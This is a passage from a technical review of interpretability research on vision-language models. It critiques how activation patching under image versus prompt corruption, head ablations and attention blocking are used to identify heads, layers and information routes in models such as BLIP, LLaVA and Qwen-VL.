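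Joint corruption was a by-product of this sampling. Nikankin and colleagues did not separate pairs where one input changed from pairs where both did, so their results cannot isolate the effect of joint corruption. They also estimated each component's effect from gradients, because patching every component directly would have taken too long.

No published study appears to have patched the same examples under image, prompt and joint corruption, or across all four combinations of clean or corrupted image and prompt. Computing time may be one reason. At the speed Golovanevsky and colleagues reported for LLaVA-1.5, patching in one direction between the four pairs of combinations that differ only in the image or only in the prompt would take 360 to 384 hours on one consumer graphics card. Patching in both directions would double that.

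## How the corrupted modality changes the heads and layers found

Two studies have corrupted the image and the prompt separately in the same models. Golovanevsky and colleagues used BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Lietzow and colleagues used five newer models. In each study, some heads mattered under both corruptions and others under only one. A third study, by Nikankin and colleagues, instead compared the same tasks posed as pictures and as text, though the results can look similar.

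### Layers in BLIP and LLaVA

Golovanevsky and colleagues first patched whole modules, meaning the output of one layer's self-attention, cross-attention or MLP at one word. The MLP effects were concentrated in the middle layers with image corruption and in the early to middle layers with prompt corruption.

Some of this difference would arise in any model, because the two corruptions enter at different places. Replacing the answer options makes the clean and corrupted runs differ at those words before the first layer. Replacing the photograph leaves the words unchanged, so patching an MLP at the answer word can have no effect until attention has brought in information from the image. This delay alone would push the effects of image corruption towards later layers.

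The attention results for LLaVA have a similar complication. With prompt corruption, the effects peaked at the correct answer word in layers 0 and 21. The corruption replaced that word, so a patch in layer 0 may do little more than restore it. The peak at layer 21 is harder to explain this way. In BLIP, cross-attention had a comparable peak at layer 3.

Golovanevsky and colleagues corrupt the image and say that LLaVA's self-attention in layers 16–25 attends away from the answer word. Their evidence is a map of restored probabilities, which measures the effect of a patch rather than where a head attends. The map does support their observation that the important position shifts from the answer word in early layers to the marker for the assistant's turn in later layers.

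### Heads found under one corruption or both

Golovanevsky and colleagues patched individual heads and looked for those whose average effect was more than two standard deviations above the mean for all heads. Zhang and Nanda used a similar rule for language models, but also counted heads more than two standard deviations below the mean. Golovanevsky and colleagues call a head "universal" if it passes consistently on all three datasets (SVO-Probes, MIT-States and the faces), and they sort universal heads by the corruption under which the heads pass.

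| Model | Image corruption only ("vision") | Both ("multimodal") | Prompt corruption only ("text") |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | L5.H3 | L3.H0 | L0.H11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12 heads in layers 14–20 | 6 or 7 heads in layers 16–31 | L22.H16, L29.H19 |

The number of shared heads in LLaVA is uncertain because the paper's counts are inconsistent. The main text lists seven. The table has eight entries, but L16.H24 appears twice, and it lists L28.H7 where the text has L28.H2. An appendix counts six. The text and the table agree on six heads: L16.H24, L18.H10, L18.H30, L19.H15, L21.H30 and L31.H27. Follow-up work could start with those six and test both candidates in layer 28.

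Passing on all three datasets is a strict test. If the effects followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of heads would pass on any one dataset. If the datasets were also independent, the expected number of LLaVA's 1,024 heads passing on all three by chance would be about 0.01. The datasets are not independent, since they share a question format and a patched position, but chance is still unlikely to explain 20 or so heads.

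The labels given to the heads are less reliable than the identification of the heads themselves. Suppose a head scores 2.1 standard deviations above the mean with image corruption and 1.9 with prompt corruption. The rule labels it a vision head, although the two scores are almost the same. To show that a head depends more on the image than on the prompt, a researcher has to compare its two effects directly and report the uncertainty in the difference.

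The shared heads also have more than one explanation. Golovanevsky and colleagues suggest that the image and the text convey similar information to the model, and they attribute LLaVA's small number of text heads to the way it mixes image and text tokens in one sequence. But answering their questions always requires both inputs, because the prompt gives two options and only the image shows which is right. Some of the shared heads may therefore just pass on an answer that has already been computed, like the late heads discussed earlier.

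In LLaVA, image corruption finds vision heads in layers 14–20, while prompt corruption finds two text heads later, in layers 22 and 29. This is the reverse of the MLP pattern, so image corruption does not always find the later components, even within this one study. The patched position may explain the difference. The heads were patched at the assistant's marker, which is the same in both prompts, so information about the changed answer options has to reach that position before patching any head there can have an effect.

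### The roles assigned to the heads

To work out what the universal heads do, Golovanevsky and colleagues looked at which image patches they attend to. In BLIP, a few "outlier" patches receive very high attention weights but show nothing informative. The three heads differ in how they treat these patches and the object in question.

- L3.H0, the shared head, links a word to the patches that show it. In the photographs of faces, it links the emotion to the mouth. They call this object detection.
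- L5.H3, the vision head, attends away from the object and towards the outliers, which they call object suppression. With faces, it moves attention away from the outliers instead.
- L0.H11, the text head, also moves attention away from the outliers and spreads it evenly over the other patches. They call this outlier suppression.

The patching results show that these heads affect the answer, but their roles are inferred from attention maps. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that attention gives a plausible but not necessarily faithful explanation of a prediction.

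L0.H11 shows the gap between the two kinds of evidence. BLIP's image vectors do not depend on the question, so under prompt corruption this head's output can change only if its attention weights change. If it spread its attention identically for every word, its output would be the same in both runs and its score would be 0. Its effect must therefore come from differences in its attention between words, which the description "outlier suppression" leaves out.

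In LLaVA, all the shared heads appeared to perform outlier suppression. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads in BLIP connect words to parts of the image and that self-attention heads in LLaVA do not. However, they base the roles in LLaVA on the shared heads, and the twelve heads found only with image corruption are a more obvious place to look for such a connection. Golovanevsky and colleagues also examined attention from the assistant's marker, and by then the model may already have moved the visual information to the words of the question, as Salazar and colleagues found in another model.

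### Dividing each effect by its own total

In BLIP, effects on SVO-Probes and MIT-States reached 20% with image corruption and 6% with prompt corruption. The percentages are hard to interpret because the formula in the paper gives a difference in logits. Golovanevsky and colleagues infer that BLIP relies more on the image than on the text, contrary to earlier findings that vision-language models rely on text. In LLaVA, both corruptions had similar effects.

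The conclusion does not follow, because the two corruptions differ in strength. Replacing the answer options probably creates a smaller difference between the clean and corrupted runs than swapping the photograph does, so a patch has less to restore.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Here one head has effects in the same proportion as BLIP's 20% and 6%.

| Corruption | LD clean | LD corrupted | Total effect | Head's effect | Head's share |
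|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The head's raw effect is more than three times as large with image corruption, but the head restores a smaller share of what the corruption removed. If the total effect of prompt corruption were 1.5 instead of 1.0, the two shares would be equal. The paper does not report the totals, so the published figures are compatible with either case.

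Dividing each effect by the total gives the restoration score defined earlier. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* also normalises its effects this way. LLaVA's results need the same correction. If prompt corruption is also weaker in LLaVA, equal raw effects would mean the heads restore a larger share of the total under prompt corruption.

When some gaps are close to zero, dividing a head's average effect by the average gap is safer than averaging the share of the gap it recovers on each question. Suppose a head reduces a gap of 4.0 by 0.2 on one question and a gap of 0.1 by 0.1 on another. The shares are 0.05 and 1.00, and their average is 0.53, almost all of it from a question that the corruption hardly affected. Dividing the average effect (0.15) by the average gap (2.05) gives 0.07.

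This correction does not change the lists of universal heads. Dividing every head's average effect by the same number also divides the standard deviation by that number, so the same heads pass the cutoff. The lists could change only if the researcher divided the effects for each question separately.

Normalised scores still would not measure how much BLIP relies on the picture. A head's share shows how much of the effect passes through that head, and a large share may only mean that the effect passes through few heads. BLIP also needs the picture to answer these questions correctly, because nothing in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" indicates the answer. A test of reliance needs questions on which the picture and the text each support an answer, as in the experiments by Barua and colleagues.

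### Changing the question or the picture of a recoloured object

Lietzow and colleagues used such questions and normalised their scores. In their main experiment, they compared the "here" and "usually" questions about a recoloured object, described earlier. For a blue strawberry, "blue" is the visual answer and "red" is the knowledge answer.

As a check, they also ran an image contrast, keeping the question fixed and swapping the blue strawberry for the original red one. The prompt contrast should pick out components that determine which source the model uses, while the image contrast should pick out those that detect the colour.

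The prompt contrast used only the objects for which a model gave both answers correctly. Out of 467 objects, there were 73 for Qwen-VL 3B, 80 for LLaVA-NeXT, 121 and 177 for the two sizes of PaliGemma, and 212 for Qwen-VL 7B.

Patching the last position in both directions gave every head two restoration scores. The selected heads were more than two standard deviations from the centre along the first principal component, the line along which the heads' pairs of scores varied most. "Promoting" heads move the answer towards that of the run they were patched from, and "suppressing" heads move it away.

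#### The same layers under both contrasts

Before turning to heads, Lietzow and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. They defined the critical window as the shortest run of layers that accounts for at least 80% of the total rise in the restoration score. With either the prompt contrast or the image contrast, the windows ranged from 7 to 16 layers long and began 52–76% of the way through the network.

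This agreement is only weak evidence that the two contrasts involve the same components. Both contrasts change the answer, so both must change the state at the last position in the layers where the model computes its answer. Two separate groups of heads writing to that position in the same layers would produce the same window.

The direction of patching mattered more than the contrast. In the prompt contrast, patching states from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than patching in the opposite direction. The gap was smallest in Qwen-VL 7B (layers 18 and 21) and largest in LLaVA-NeXT (layers 12 and 31).

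Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, used a similar prompt contrast in six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. They used the same picture, which contradicts general knowledge, and changed the instruction from "Consider only the image" to "Ignore the image". Patching attention outputs at the last position again identified a limited band of middle-to-upper layers in each model. The widest band was 12 layers (10 to 21) in Qwen3.5-4B.

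The models needed fine-tuning first, because the original ones followed both instructions on too few examples. The bands might therefore partly reflect the extra training. However, a single direction learned from the fine-tuned models also worked in the original ones. Setting it to the appropriate value, without any instruction, raised the share of examples with both answers right from 14.7% to 37.7%. Using a random direction instead lowered that share to 5.9%.

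#### Different effects when the heads are removed

Lietzow and colleagues selected 2.5–4.8% of each model's heads with the prompt contrast and 1.6–5.8% with the image contrast. Of the heads selected with the image contrast, 61% were also selected with the prompt contrast. They then set the promoting heads' outputs at the last position to zero and counted how many answers flipped to the competing colour.

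| Model | Prompt-contrast heads removed: knowledge answers flipped | Prompt-contrast heads removed: visual answers flipped | Image-contrast heads removed: knowledge answers flipped | Image-contrast heads removed: visual answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
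| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In Qwen-VL 3B, removing the prompt-contrast heads destroys most knowledge answers and hardly affects the visual ones. Removing the image-contrast heads does the opposite, though less completely. With only about 70 examples, each answer accounts for 1.4% of the total. LLaVA-NeXT has a similar pattern, and Qwen-VL 7B has a much weaker one.

The other components responded differently. The next table gives the percentages of flipped knowledge answers first and flipped visual answers second. A dash means the selection rule selected nothing to remove.

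| Model | Suppressing heads, prompt contrast | Suppressing heads, image contrast | Promoting MLPs, prompt contrast | Promoting MLPs, image contrast | Suppressing MLPs, prompt contrast | Suppressing MLPs, image contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 19.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 74.0 / 1.4 | 71.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 0.0 | 10.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 28.8 / 1.4 | 28.5 / 1.5 | – | – |
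| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 6.2 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 0.0 | – | – | 23.8 / 1.2 | 38.5 / 1.3 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 5.8 / 0.0 | 6.1 / 0.0 | – | – | 18.2 / 0.0 | 16.5 / 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 6.2 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | – | – | 11.3 / 1.1 | 10.5 / 1.2 |

For MLPs, whether the image or the prompt was changed made little difference outside LLaVA-NeXT. Even the MLPs selected by changing the image affected knowledge answers and barely affected visual ones. In the Qwen models, the promoting MLPs found by changing the prompt are close to the output (layers 30–32 of 36 in the 3B model), where a component is likely to change whenever the answer does.

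### Shared heads or separate heads?

Lietzow and colleagues interpret the 61% overlap as evidence that the two contrasts involve overlapping components. They also stress that removing image-contrast heads flips at most 40.6% of visual answers, whereas removing prompt-contrast heads flips at least 68% of knowledge answers. They argue that both contrasts show visual answers are harder to disrupt.

The overlap is far above chance, since only 2.5–4.8% of the image-contrast heads would also appear in the prompt-contrast set if the two selections were unrelated. However, the overlap figure counts promoting and suppressing heads together, so a head that switched between the two would still count as shared. The study also does not report the overlap for individual models.

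Results for single heads suggest that the overlap leaves out some of the most important ones. In Qwen-VL 3B, removing L26.H5 alone flipped 41.1% of knowledge answers, and L31.H3 alone 37.0%. Removing all the promoting heads found with the image contrast flipped only 1.4%, and removing the suppressing ones flipped none. Neither head can be in either group unless removing other heads in the same group cancelled its effect. The same reasoning applies to LLaVA-NeXT, where removing L31.H27 alone flipped 26.2% of knowledge answers and removing the image-contrast groups flipped 3.8% and 9.0%.

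The result for Qwen-VL 7B is less clear, because its knowledge answers depend on many heads that each contribute a little. Of the answers that flipped when all 21 prompt-contrast heads were removed, 85.5% did not flip when any single head was removed alone. Removing an image-contrast group could therefore flip almost no knowledge answers even if the group contained several of the 21.

For Qwen-VL 3B and LLaVA-NeXT, the removal results fit two partly separate groups of heads better than a single group. One group makes the model answer from knowledge, and the other helps it report the colour in the picture. The groups may share some heads, such as late ones that write the answer. Removing the prompt-only, image-only and shared heads separately would test this directly.

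The claim that visual answers are more robust is compatible with separate groups of heads, but the comparison misses some errors because it counts an answer as flipped only if it changes to the competing colour. If removing a head makes the model call the blue strawberry green, the visual answer is wrong but the flip rate does not rise. Reporting plain accuracy as well would show whether the image-contrast heads matter more than the table suggests.

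PaliGemma does not show the reversal. Removing its image-contrast heads flipped more knowledge answers than visual ones in both sizes, 35.7% versus 17.4% in the 3B model and 25.7% versus 1.8% in the 10B model. The heads found by changing the image therefore had a similar effect to those found by changing the question.

One possible reason is the difference in attention described earlier. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, a head that shifts its attention can determine which source is used while another head carries the colour. PaliGemma's heads keep 50–90% of their attention on the image under both questions, so a single head could pass on either answer, and changing either the picture or the question would change its output. This explanation is an inference from the attention patterns, and no one has tested it.

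#### Changing the data instead of the contrast

Lietzow and colleagues found most of the same heads when they kept the prompt contrast but switched to WHOOPS!, a benchmark of strange scenes such as a snowplow clearing sand. The answers were no longer colours, and each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples. The procedure still recovered 66 of the 74 promoting heads across the five models. Counting suppressing heads as well, it recovered 92 of 109, or 84%.

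The overlap between contrasts is lower, at 61%, even though both used the same recoloured objects. This suggests that changing the corrupted modality alters the list of heads more than changing the subject matter does, but the comparison is rough because the two percentages have different denominators.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) reached a similar result without patching. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention each sent to a relevant part of the image, and compared the top 100 under different settings.

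| What changed | Heads shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the data) | 96–99 |
| Images, from comic strips to photographs | 84 (median) |
| Type of question | 55 (median) |
| Positions whose attention they measured | 49 (median) |

The question types were "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?" and requests such as "Find the truck." Attention scores do not show whether a model uses a head, so these numbers are not direct evidence about corruption. They do show that a list of visual heads can repeat almost perfectly on new data of the same kind and still depend heavily on the question.

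### The same task as a picture and as text

Nikankin and colleagues asked why models do better on a task in text than on the same task in a picture. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object in a given position, recalling facts and judging the mood of a scene. In the text version of counting, the prompt contains the list "book tree book cup cup ball tree" and the model has to count the trees. In the picture version, an image shows the objects and the question is almost the same.

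For each version, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons that accounts for the behaviour. They used the random pairs and gradient estimates described earlier, pairing pictures only with pictures and texts only with texts. They ranked components by the absolute value of their estimated effects, so both helpful and harmful components could rank highly. They kept the top-ranked components and replaced the states of all others with those from the paired prompt. The circuit was the smallest set that preserved more than 80% of the logit difference, on a scale where 0 is the result with every component replaced.

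On average, the circuits for text contained 7% of the components, and those for pictures contained 15%. Nikankin and colleagues expected this difference because they count a component separately at each position, and pictures have more tokens.

#### Few shared components, but similar functions

The overlap score is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either circuit, adjusted so that random circuits of the same sizes would score 0 and identical circuits would score 1. The average overlap was 18%, but it varied greatly by position.

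| Position | Contents | Average overlap | Effect of exchanging this part of the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The picture, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0 | No better than random components |
| Question | The same question in both versions | 12% | Little loss |
| Last position | The point where the answer begins | 38% | Little loss |

This measure is stricter than the one Lietzow and colleagues used. If two sets of 100 heads have 61 in common, 61% of either set is shared, but the ratio of shared heads to all heads is 61 / 139, or 44%. Set beside the 38% at the last position, their 61% therefore looks more different than it is. (The two studies also differ in models, components and selection rules, so the numbers cannot be compared precisely.)

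The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which Nikankin and colleagues exchanged components between the text and picture circuits. For example, they ran the text version of a task with the picture circuit's components active at the question's positions and left the rest of the text circuit unchanged. If the circuit still worked, the picture components could do the same job at those positions. They compared the result with that from random sets of components of the same size.

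Swapping the components at the question or the last position did little harm to performance, despite the low overlap. Different components can therefore perform similar functions, so a short list of shared heads is weak evidence that a model handles pictures and text in unrelated ways. The same caution applies when comparing the heads found by corrupting the image with those found by corrupting the prompt.

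Exchanging the components at the data positions was no better than using random ones. Nikankin and colleagues located the main difference between the modalities at these positions and found that the states of image tokens become similar to those of the matching text only in later layers. By then, much of the information has already moved to the question tokens.

They tested this by copying the image tokens' later states back into earlier layers of the same model. With the best layers for each task, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. Doing the same to text helped less in 79% of the settings they compared, so extra processing alone probably does not explain the gain. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for mood in Pixtral.

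#### Changing the format is different from changing the corrupted input

These results do not show which heads and layers a researcher would find by corrupting the image and the prompt of the same question separately. Both corruptions would start from the same clean run, in which the model uses one set of components, so a difference between the two lists of heads and layers would show which components depend on which input.

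Changing the format from image to text also changes the clean run, replacing hundreds of image tokens with a few words. The model can then use different components to find the same fact, and the overlap between the two sets of components measures how much they differ.

| Comparison | Clean runs | Corrupted runs | What different lists of heads can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or prompt corruption | The same picture and question | A different picture, or a different question | Which heads depend on each input |
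| Picture or text format | A picture in one, a text in the other | Another picture, or another text | Which heads the model uses for each format |

In the toy model from earlier, corrupting the image identifies head A, which supplies the image fact a, and corrupting the prompt identifies head B, which supplies the prompt fact b. The clean run is the same in both cases and uses both heads. Suppose instead that a written description replaces the picture, and a third head, D, supplies fact a from the text. Head A is then inactive even in the clean run. The picture and the description also give different lists of heads, but here the lists differ because the model uses D instead of A.

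Changing the format can also change how hard the task is. Gemma-3-12B answered 76.1% of the colour-and-position questions correctly from text and 46.0% from pictures. Qwen2-VL got 99.2% of the arithmetic right from text and 67.6% from pictures. So some differences between circuits may come from uncertainty in the model's answer.

Even a single sentence can be easier for a model to use than a picture with the same content. Li and colleagues built 3,049 examples in which a picture and a matching sentence contradict general knowledge in the same way. Before fine-tuning, the six models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time when told to, but the picture only 45.7% of the time. When told to ignore the evidence, they succeeded 69.5% of the time with sentences and 68.9% with pictures. A researcher who kept only correctly answered examples would lose many more pictures than sentences from the "follow"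 condition, so the image and text circuits would come from different sets of questions. Keeping only the examples that a model answers correctly in both formats avoids this but leaves a smaller and easier sample.

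## Telling the route a model normally uses from a fallback

When a researcher corrupts the image, the choice of replacement can reverse the result. Salazar and colleagues patched one model on the same questions with two replacements, a second picture and random noise. With the second picture, the states at the question's words hardly affected which object the model named, but with noise, those states were usually enough to recover the right name.

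### Two routes from the image to the answer

In a model such as Qwen3-VL, visual information can reach the last position in two ways. On the direct route, the last position attends to the image positions. On the text-mediated route, the question positions attend to the image positions first, and the last position then attends to the question positions.

Salazar and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B on recognition (what an object is), relations (where one object is relative to another) and localisation (where an object is in the picture), using both drawn shapes and photographs. The prompt asked for a single word and listed no options.

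The first experiment used pairs of pictures with different answers to the same question. At every layer, the researchers replaced the states at the question's words with those from the run on the other picture. The image positions kept their own states, so the last position received conflicting information. If the picture shows a circle and the question's states come from a run on a star, the answer "circle" means that the model followed the image, and "star" means that it followed the question's states.

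In the second experiment, the model received a noise image, and the question's states came from a clean run on the original picture.

| Task | Pictures | Second picture: followed the image | Second picture: followed the question's states | Noise image: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawn | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 96.7% | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Relations | Drawn | 2.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
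| Relations | Photographs | 8.6% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Localisation | Drawn | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 10.1% | 89.9% | 95.8% |

When the image was corrupted by replacing it with a second picture, the model's answers followed the image for recognition and the question's states for relations. For localisation, the result depended on the kind of picture, as described earlier. When the image was corrupted with noise, patching the question's states recovered most answers in every row.

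Patching one layer at a time showed the same division. In recognition, patching the question's words had no effect at any layer, while patching the image positions still had an effect in the later layers.

InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern, with somewhat weaker effects at the question's words. LLaVA-1.5-7B did too, except that it used the text-mediated route for localisation even with drawn shapes. The route a model normally uses does not always determine every answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the states at the question's words determined only 79.5% of answers about relations between drawn shapes.

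### A competing image and an empty one

Both experiments copy the question's states into another run. When the image positions in that run hold a second picture, they supply a competing answer, so the experiment shows which source determines the model's answer when both are available. Salazar and colleagues treat this as evidence of what the model normally uses. Noise in the image positions supplies no competing answer, so that experiment shows whether the question's states are sufficient on their own, and thus what the model could use.

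Salazar and colleagues describe the text-mediated route as a fallback that the model switches to when the direct route fails, but a model that never switches could give the same results. In a hypothetical model of this kind, the logit difference between "circle" and "star" is the sum of a contribution from each route.

| Run | Direct route | Question's words | Logit difference | P("circle") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
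| Picture of a circle | 9 | 3 | 12 | > 0.999 |
| Circle, with question states from a star | 9 | −3 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Noise, with question states from a circle | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

The model appears not to use the question's words in the second row and to depend on them in the third, although it combines the two routes the same way in every row. Redundant information alone can explain both results.

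The second row also shows the weakness, described earlier, of the probabilities that Salazar and colleagues used. Replacing the question's states moves the logit difference a quarter of the way from 12 (its value for a circle) to −12 (its value for a star), so the restoration score is 0.25. The score is 0.002 when calculated from probabilities. A score near zero in the recognition task could therefore hide a regular contribution from the question's words.

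Measuring the logit difference could also test whether the model switches to a fallback. In the example, swapping the question's states between circle and star changes the logit difference by 6, whether or not the direct route is working. If a model relied more on the question's words after losing the direct route, the swap would change the logit difference more than it did when the route was working.

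Even an "empty" replacement image can interfere with the result. For recognition in photographs, accuracy was 81.9% when the replacement was noise and 91.7% when it was plain black or white. The copied states came from the same clean runs, so the replacement image caused the difference.

A blurred photograph falls between the two extremes because it weakens the evidence without supplying a rival object. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used blur, noise and low light to make seven models fail on multiple-choice questions. They then restored clean states either at the image positions or at every position after the image. In the first layer they tested, restoring the image positions recovered 92–100% of the answers, and restoring the later positions recovered 1–3%. By the last layer tested, this pattern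 had reversed. In between, each model had a band of layers, 1.3 to 4.4 layers wide on average, where restoring either set alone could recover the answer.

These results do not separate the two routes, because the later positions include the last one. Information that the last position has read directly from the image therefore counts as text. Bhutani and colleagues also point out a trap for anyone who patches in both directions. Copying degraded image states into the clean run produces the same mixture as copying all the clean later states into the degraded run:

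degraded image states + clean later states

If the text before the image is unchanged and the patch replaces the full states at one layer, these are the same experiment, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### A restoration score of 0.08 with 100% accuracy

When Salazar and colleagues used drawn shapes and a noise image, patching the question's states gave 100% accuracy on localisation but a restoration score of only 0.08. They measured accuracy by comparing only the four allowed answers ("top", "bottom", "left" and "right"), while the restoration score used probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

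After patching, the model's most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. The correct word therefore had little probability, though it always ranked above the other three allowed answers. The noise image alone produced "now" every time.

Invented numbers show how the logit difference avoids this problem.

| Run | P("left") | P("right") | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
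| Noise | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Noise, question's states restored | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.9 |

The restoration score is 0.05 / 0.60, or 0.08, when computed from the probability of "left", and 3.9 / 4.1, or about 0.95, when computed from the logit difference. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the probability that goes to "center" doesn't affect it.

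The model's actual answer had become "center", which neither the logit difference nor the accuracy over four words would show. "Center" was also the most likely word in 184 of the 400 clean runs, and "left" or "right" was the most likely in the other 216. "Top" and "bottom" were therefore never the most likely word in a clean run, even though clean accuracy over the four words was 100%. Checking the most likely word in the full vocabulary before patching would show that the prompt needs changing. When the prompt listed the four options, the restoration score rose to 0.80.

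### Listing the answer options

Listing the answer options in the prompt can also change the route. Salazar and colleagues repeated the paired-picture experiment with an instruction such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle." For recognition, patching the question's words had no effect without this list, but when the list was included, patching them at a single middle layer changed a substantial share of answers to match the other picture.

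Listing the options did not make the task noticeably easier or harder, since accuracy on drawn shapes was 100% with or without the list, and accuracy on photographs rose only from 97.9% to 100% with it. Rewording the question while keeping the same answer format did not change the main route on any task. For relations and localisation, listing the options changed the size of the effects but not the main route.

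One possible reason is that the options give the model somewhere to store the result of a comparison. The word "circle" comes after the image, so its position can attend to the image and record a match. The last position can then find the matching word. An open question has no option words where a match could be recorded. This is an inference, and patching the correct option separately from the rest of the question would test it.

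The effect matters for every multiple-choice design. Golovanevsky and colleagues named two options in each question, so some of the heads they identified may carry the result of matching options to the picture and do nothing when the question is open-ended. Replacing the options, as they did to corrupt the prompt, also changes the words where this information may collect. A yes/no question such as "Is the chair made of wood?" also names a possible answer, although Salazar and colleagues did not test that format.

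Asking for reasoning also changes the format. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, shifted the state at an object's name towards that of an object in a different quarter of the picture. When the prompt asked for only the answer's letter, the shift moved answers towards the new quarter in all ten models. With "Let's think step by step", the effect almost disappeared in eight of them.

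However, Wang and Xu measured the effect at the first word of the reply, where a model that reasons first does not normally give its answer letter. In three models, they also measured it just before the answer letter, and the shift still raised the target letter's logit. The missing effect at the first word is therefore weak evidence that reasoning blocks the route.

### Blocking attention

Researchers can also test a route by blocking attention. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so those weights become zero and the attention is redistributed among the remaining positions. If accuracy falls, the model needed that connection under those conditions. Salazar and colleagues blocked three connections at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

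| Task | Pictures | Last position cannot read image | Question cannot read image | Last position cannot read question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Drawn | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | Drawn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

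Experiments with paired pictures indicated that recognition uses the direct route, but blocking that route did not reduce accuracy. A model can therefore use a route that it does not need to maintain its accuracy, and a study that relied on blocking alone would have missed the direct route.

Relations show the opposite problem. Experiments with paired pictures indicated that the model reads the answer from the question's words, but blocking the last position from reading those words had little effect. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information may pass through special tokens, such as those marking each turn of the conversation, or that the model may return to the direct route. They did not block or patch these tokens.

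This also leaves a gap in the paired-picture experiment, because a marker after the question can take information from the image and pass it to the last position. An answer based on that information would count as following the image, even though the last position had not taken it directly from the image. Adding the markers as a fourth group of positions would separate this path from the direct route.

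In LLaVA-1.5, patching again indicated the direct route for recognition, but blocking that route lowered accuracy on drawn shapes by only 0.5 points. Blocking the flow of information from the image to the question lowered it from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Other models therefore may not share the redundancy in Qwen's recognition.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies used blocking and reached opposite conclusions about LLaVA. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) asked 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started the model's reply with "It is a". They stopped the last position from attending to the object's visual tokens and those immediately around them. Doing this in all layers reduced accuracy to 67% of its original level, and doing it only in layers 15–24 reduced it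 to 82%. They concluded that the last position reads the object directly from the image.

Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, nine layers at a time, on six types of question. Blocking attention from the last position to the image had little effect on five types. Blocking attention from the question to the image in the first few layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average. They concluded that information from the image reaches the last position through the question.

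Differences in the questions explain part of the disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked open recognition questions, for which experiments with paired pictures also point to the direct route. Three of the six question types used by Zhang and colleagues listed the options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The only type with a slight direct effect was an open question. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models attach an object's location to the word that names it, which is consistent with the text-mediated route for relations.

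That does not explain why blocking the direct route reduced accuracy for Neo and colleagues but not for Salazar and colleagues, who used the same photograph questions with Qwen. Besides using different models, the two studies blocked different parts of the image. Neo and colleagues blocked only the region around the object, so the last position could still attend to the rest of the picture, which might favour a wrong answer. Salazar and colleagues blocked the whole image, which removes that influence. The two tests may therefore differ in the same way as replacing the image with a second picture differs from replacing it with noise.

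Studies still infer the normal route from blocking alone. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that also processes sound, lost accuracy when the question was blocked from reading the video and audio, but hardly any when the last position was blocked from reading them. It concluded that the information reaches the answer through the question rather than directly. The results support a route through the question, but they don't rule out a direct route that the model normally uses and can do without.

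### Answers longer than one word

Salazar and colleagues covered three tasks and measured one predicted word. They found the same routes when they started some replies with phrases such as "The dog is located at the", but the model still predicted only one word. Captions and step-by-step answers may work differently, because the model can use the image again while generating text.

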